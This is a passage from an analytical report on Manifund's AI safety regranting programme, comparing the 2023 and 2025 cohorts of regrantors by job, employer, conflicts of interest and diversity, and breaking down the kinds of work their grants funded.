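The 2025 cycle had no final rush like the one in 2023. After three of the five quarters, regrantors had given away 57% of the total, very close to the 60% that an even pace would have reached. The final quarter was one of the two slowest, and regrantors gave only $42,000 in June 2026, the last month.

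Regrantors gave the most in February 2026, when $365,000 of the month's $372,000 went to Forethought. Nanda gave it $200,000, Perez $100,000, Bates $50,000, Mangla $10,000 and Kidd $5,000. These grants made up 18% of the whole cycle's giving, and without them the first quarter of 2026 would have been the slowest of the five.

Nanda had asked Forethought to apply, which is the active grantmaking Manifund had wanted from its large regrantors in 2023, and Bates thought Forethought was at least somewhat short of money. There were also more than four months left and no sign of a deadline, so the regrantors probably weren't just getting rid of unspent money by giving it to one respectable organisation. Perez, though, had held $100,000 since mid-2025 or earlier and hadn't made any grants.

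Perez had also decided well before February. His Manifund page dates his comment endorsing Forethought to around the start of December 2025, about two months before the payment. Other grants took even longer. Hobbhahn recommended $10,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism in autumn 2025, and Manifund dates the payment to June 2026. The dashboard shows payment dates, which can be much later than the decisions. Manifund hasn't explained these delays, which are far longer than the week it advertises for urgent grants. The grantees may have been slow to sign or in no hurry.

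### The regrantors who gave nothing

Thiergart and Besiroglu made none of the 146 grants. Their combined $200,000 was about 11% of everything Manifund had promised by January 2026.

Two inactive regrantors out of thirteen is a much better rate than the Future Fund's, although Manifund's regrantors had over a year to make a grant and the Future Fund's had only about four months. The two regrantors' inactivity also did less harm than it could have in 2023, when a single large regrantor held $400,000. Because Manifund had kept some money back, it could top up Becker's and Kidd's budgets in spring 2026 without waiting for Thiergart or Besiroglu to give up theirs.

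## Classifying the cohorts: technical researchers, field-builders and policy people

Technical researchers held about 80% of the money Manifund promised its regrantors in 2023 and about 44% in 2025. The share held by field-builders and policy people rose from 4% to 36%. A few people in the 2025 cohort had jobs that fit more than one category, and classifying them differently could change that year's shares considerably. But the technical share fell under any classification applied consistently to both years.

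### Sorting by main job

The simplest rule is to sort regrantors by their main job while they held the budget, ignoring their training, their later careers and what they funded. "Technical research" covers people who study or test AI models, and people who run organisations that do. "Field-building" covers people who recruit, train or house AI safety workers. "Policy and strategy" covers people whose work concerns government, where AI is heading or how society should respond. Everyone else, including Manifund's staff, is "other".

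| Main job | People, 2023 | Budgets, 2023 | People, 2025 | Budgets, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 6 | $2.05 million (80%) | 4 | $775,000 (44%) |
| Policy and strategy | 1 | $50,000 (2%) | 3 | $325,000 (19%) |
| Field-building | 1 | $50,000 (2%) | 3 | $300,000 (17%) |
| Other | 8 | $400,000 (16%) | 3 | $350,000 (20%) |

All five large regrantors of 2023 count as technical, including Aschenbrenner, who worked on alignment at OpenAI that year. The sixth technical person is Ted Suzman, a small regrantor whom Manifund lists at ARC Evals. Counting the pools instead of the promised budgets makes little difference, since the five large regrantors shared $1.4 million (78%) of the $1.8 million available.

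The small regrantors were much more varied. Kidd, co-director of MATS according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, was the only clear field-builder. Araujo, a research manager at Rethink Priorities, was the only policy person, though he could also be classed as a field-builder. The other eight were a fund manager, a student, a blogger, a forecaster, a biosecurity specialist, an organiser of effective altruism projects and Manifund's two staff.

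The cohorts look much more alike by number of people. Technical researchers made up 38% of the regrantors in 2023 and 31% in 2025. Their share of the money fell so much mainly because Manifund stopped giving a handful of them eight times as much as everyone else.

### The hard cases of 2025

The 2025 sorting puts Nanda, Becker, Perez and Hobbhahn in technical research, Ngo, Larsen and Thiergart in policy and strategy, Kidd, Mangla and Bates in field-building, and Leech, Besiroglu and Abramovitch in "other". At least six of these placements are debatable, and each row below reclassifies one or more of them.

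| Sorting | Technical | Policy and strategy | Field-building | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 44% | 19% | 17% | 20% |
| Ngo counts as technical | 51% | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Thiergart counts as technical | 50% | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| Leech counts as technical | 53% | 19% | 17% | 11% |
| Besiroglu counts as technical | 50% | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| Becker counts as policy and strategy | 33% | 30% | 17% | 20% |
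| Mangla counts as policy and strategy | 44% | 24% | 11% | 20% |
| Ngo, Thiergart, Leech and Besiroglu all count as technical | 71% | 6% | 17% | 6% |

Ngo is hard to classify as either a technical researcher or a policy person because he calls himself an "AI safety and governance researcher". Manifund put him in neither category. Its 2026 list of possible regrantors has a heading for policy and advocacy, but Ngo appears under "take-havers", meaning people with good and unusual opinions about AI.

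Thiergart directed a group working on AI security and had previously led research for the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation. Technical governance is research on how governments or companies could check and enforce rules about AI, so the earlier job involved both technical research and policy.

Becker's classification matters most because he had the second-largest budget. His background is in economics and AI research. METR's tests of AI systems seem technical, but people often use the results to forecast AI progress, which is a strategy question. Moving him from the technical group to the policy and strategy group leaves technical researchers with only a slight lead.

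Mangla changed jobs during the cycle. The launch announcement listed Mangla at Constellation, a field-building organisation. By December 2025 Mangla was at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work is closer to strategy, and later became its chief operating officer. An operations job there could reasonably count as either field-building or strategy.

Leech ran a research consultancy with no single subject. His Manifund profile page, *Gavin Leech*, lists technical alignment, control and security projects as his main funding interests. Classifying regrantors by interest would therefore make him technical, but only about 10% of what he gave in the 2025 cycle went to technical research.

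Adding four of these people raises the 2025 technical share to 71%, still below the 80% of 2023. A more serious problem with the comparison is that Gleave and Hendrycks, both in the 2023 cohort, ran organisations that did more than research. FAR AI had a co-working space, for example, and Hendrycks's centre later started a publication. If running an organisation doesn't count as technical research, the 2023 share drops to 49%. But the same rule excludes Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, which lowers the 2025 share to 39%. The decline is then ten percentage points instead of 36.

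### What can be said about 2024

Five people have a documented budget or large grant from the second round, and these total at least $1.175 million. For Gleave, the total counts the $225,000 deposit shown in Manifund's *Adam Gleave* instead of his largest grant.

Nanda, Gleave and Hendrycks were clearly technical researchers, and together had at least $725,000, or 62% of the known money. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024, the month the round was due to start, and became an investor. Under the rule he belongs in "other" for most of that year, but counting him as technical raises the technical researchers' share to 79%.

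Kidd had the remaining 21%. His bigger budget alone explains the rise in field-building from 2%. None of the five worked mainly on policy.

Manifund says Becker took part every year, but Manifund's *Joel Becker*, which lists his transactions, shows no deposit between his $50,000 in 2023 and his $100,000 in 2025. He had spent the first budget by early 2024, so he may have kept the title without getting new money. These five account for all but $325,000 of the planned pool, so the missing part of the cohort could still change the mix.

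### Employers

| Employer | Budgets, 2023 | Budgets, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $800,000 (31%) | $125,000 (7%) |
| OpenAI | $400,000 (16%) | None |
| Google DeepMind | None | $350,000 (20%) |
| METR, called ARC Evals in 2023 | $50,000 (2%) | $200,000 (11%) |
| All others | $1.3 million (51%) | $1.075 million (61%) |

Staff of the three big AI companies held almost half the money in 2023 and just over a quarter in 2025. The 2023 share was that high because three of the five people D chose worked at Anthropic or OpenAI.

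A regrantor who works at an AI company sees research that outsiders don't, which may be why Manifund counts so many such regrantors among its best. But they may also favour work their employer likes or avoid funding its critics. That risk was somewhat lower in 2025, when more of the budget went to regrantors at independent bodies. Two of them, Becker and Hobbhahn, worked for organisations that test the companies' models and together had 17% of the budgets.

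Jobs change quickly, though. Becker's profile still listed METR as his employer in November 2026, after Manifund had reported that he was at Anthropic. If the people and budgets were unchanged, Anthropic staff would now control 19% of the money.

### Former grantees

Among the 2025 regrantors, Besiroglu, Thiergart, Hobbhahn, Leech and Perez were former grantees. Perez counts as one because Aschenbrenner's $400,000 in 2023 went to projects Perez was mentoring. The five held $575,000, a third of the 2025 budgets. The first cohort could not have had a similar group, because Manifund had barely begun making grants.

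Three more received money for their own work after becoming regrantors. Manifund's account page *Ryan Kidd* lists donations to MATS, including $150,000 in late 2023. Becker raised about $8,000 for a study of airborne disease. Nanda, Kidd and Chen gave $5,000 each to Larsen's team in May 2025, soon after Manifund announced Larsen as a regrantor. Adding these three brings the total to $975,000, or 56% of the budgets.

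Some of this overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and $5,000 is unlikely to buy anyone's loyalty. But people who had already sought or received money through Manifund controlled most of the 2025 money.

### The complaint about diversity

A reader of the 2023 launch post worried that the regrantors' networks were too similar. The reader argued that if the regrantors all know the same people, they will find the same projects, and regranting will lose much of its advantage over a central funder.

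The reader saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and very few from Asia, and wanted more women and more people from the humanities and social sciences. They also suggested appointing someone who approached catastrophic risks from outside effective altruism, or a sceptic of longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority.

A regrantor living in Latin America replied that their location had "basically no effect" on what they funded. They thought Manifund should look for people who know about different opportunities and disagree about approaches, and that it had done a decent job of this. They cited the regrantors working on pandemics and the different ways the others approached AI safety.

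Manifund was more willing to accept the criticism. It conceded the tilt towards the Bay Area and was disappointed that even Britain, the other main centre of effective altruism, had so little representation. It blamed this on being based in San Francisco and asked for suggestions.

Another reader asked, apparently as a joke, whether Manifund should recruit Trump supporters and people with no formal education, since these groups were missing too. Manifund replied that it would love to find regrantors who were Republicans or hadn't been to college.

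Britain is better represented in the 2025 list than in the 2023 one. Nanda and Hobbhahn work for Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, which have their headquarters in London, and together they account for 26% of the 2025 budgets. Including Leech, who was a fellow at a research centre in Cambridge, raises the share to 34%. No 2023 regrantor had an obviously British employer. These figures are a rough guide, because Manifund doesn't publish where regrantors live.

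The 2025 cohort also seems to include more women. In 2023, two of the 16 regrantors were women (Kleinwaks and Weinberg), with 4% of the money promised. Going only by first names, three of the 13 in 2025 were women (Bates, Mangla and Thiergart), with 17% of the money promised. Thiergart made no grants, so women's share of the money given away that year was about 10%.

The list shows no comparable progress on Africa, Latin America or Asia. None of the thirteen worked for an organisation with its main office in those regions, although Manifund had said it wanted to cover China.

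The range of professions narrowed. Half of the 2023 regrantors had main jobs outside AI safety, including one in biosecurity. By 2025 only Abramovitch, Besiroglu and perhaps Leech did, and nobody was a biosecurity specialist. The programme's scope had also narrowed, which was likely to make the group less varied. Manifund called its first round "Longtermist Regrants" and invited proposals on biological risks and forecasting as well as AI, but in its 2025 announcement it described regrantors as experts in AI safety.

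Regrantors from outside effective altruism are harder to count because most profiles don't mention the movement. Abramovitch calls himself an effective altruist, and Kidd ran an effective altruism student group for about three years. Besiroglu was probably the closest to the dissenter the reader had wanted, because his company, Mechanize, aims to automate work with AI. He made no grants, so his choices can't be compared with those of the other regrantors.

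The regrantors' grants give some support to both sides of the argument about geography. Kidd is Australian and has disclosed personal and professional ties to AI safety groups there. He gave about $5,000 to an AI safety hub in Sydney and another $5,000 for travel to New Zealand's first AI safety conference, which suggests that where someone comes from affects what they hear about. But a well-connected person can also choose to look beyond their own region. Kidd asked for proposals to open community spaces in places such as Japan, France and Bangalore, and gave $12,000 to an AI governance exchange focused on China.

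### What the regrantors funded

In 2023 the grants closely matched the regrantors' jobs. Manifund classified $1.57 million of the $2.06 million that went to projects, or 76%, as technical AI safety. Technical researchers had held 80% of the budgets. AI governance received $112,000, or 5%. The average technical project got about $58,000 and the average governance project about $11,000.

These totals cover everything Manifund funded that year, including projects funded by individual donors or through impact certificates. The categories also overlap, so a project on technical governance could appear in both. Even so, technical work clearly got most of the money.

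Manifund hasn't published the same breakdown for the 2025 cycle, but its dashboard gives enough detail to sort the grants by title and description. "Public communication" needs its own row here because regrantors spent a lot on films, journalism and explanations of AI for the public.

| Kind of work funded, 2025 cycle | All regrantors | Nanda, Becker, Perez and Hobbhahn | The other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
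| Technical research | 32% | 39% | 24% |
| Policy and strategy | 25% | 31% | 19% |
| Field-building | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Public communication | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Other | 7% | 5% | 9% |

The four technical researchers gave half of all the money granted, more than their 44% share of the January budgets, partly because Becker received a top-up. They spent less than two-fifths of it on technical research, though this was still a larger share than the other regrantors spent. A regrantor's job is therefore some guide to their grants, but a much weaker one than it seemed in 2023.

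The technical research share probably fell less than the drop from 76% to 32% suggests, because Manifund may have counted training programmes such as MATS as technical in 2023. But even if all the 2025 cycle's field-building grants counted as technical research, the share would be only 52%.

Almost all the money the four researchers gave to strategy went to Forethought, in two grants from Nanda and Perez. Without those grants, technical research would make up 56% of the four researchers' giving and strategy about 1%, so the figures aren't evidence of a general turn towards strategy among technical people.

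Nanda valued Forethought's high-level thinking about what people should do as AI advances. For Perez, a strategy grant was also a way to improve technical research. He wrote that Forethought's work had been among the biggest influences on his own safety research, and had led him and some of his collaborators to areas they hadn't considered.

Motive makes other grants hard to classify too. Becker gave $72,000 to AI Digest, which makes interactive demonstrations of AI for the public. He liked that it tested AI systems in less artificial conditions than ordinary benchmarks do, which is close to what METR was trying to do. Aschenbrenner's $200,000 for a benchmark at Epoch AI looks technical, but Manifund quoted him saying that good benchmarks help inform policymakers. Counting AI Digest as technical would raise the technical share for the whole cycle from 32% to 37%.

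Nanda's giving changed the most. He had spent about $118,000 of his 2024 budget by the end of March 2025, and $99,000 of that, or 84%, went to technical research, mainly on the inner workings of neural networks. In the 2025 cycle he gave about $122,000 to technical research, 27% of a much larger total. Besides funding Forethought, he paid $60,000 for a fellowship for AI bloggers and $50,000 for advice to philanthropists. Manifund's record of his account shows that he kept funding about as much technical work as before and put nearly all the extra money elsewhere.

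Kidd, a field-builder, gave 47% of his money to technical research, a much larger share than Nanda did. His job included meeting new researchers, many of whom needed a few thousand dollars for a project or a conference trip.

The policy and strategy people funded very little policy work. Ngo gave his entire $120,000 to training programmes, a residency and a seminar. Larsen's closest grant to policy work was $40,000 for very theoretical strategy research on how AI systems should reason about other agents they can't communicate with. He gave the same amount to a technical project on world models, which are AI systems' internal representations of their surroundings.

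Only four grants in the cycle were plainly about governance or treaties. They came to about $28,000, or 1.4% of the total, and Kidd made all of them. Manifund's 2023 label was probably broader, so this doesn't prove that governance's share fell. Still, appointing more policy people in 2026 may not by itself produce more policy grants, especially as Manifund can rarely pay for lobbying.
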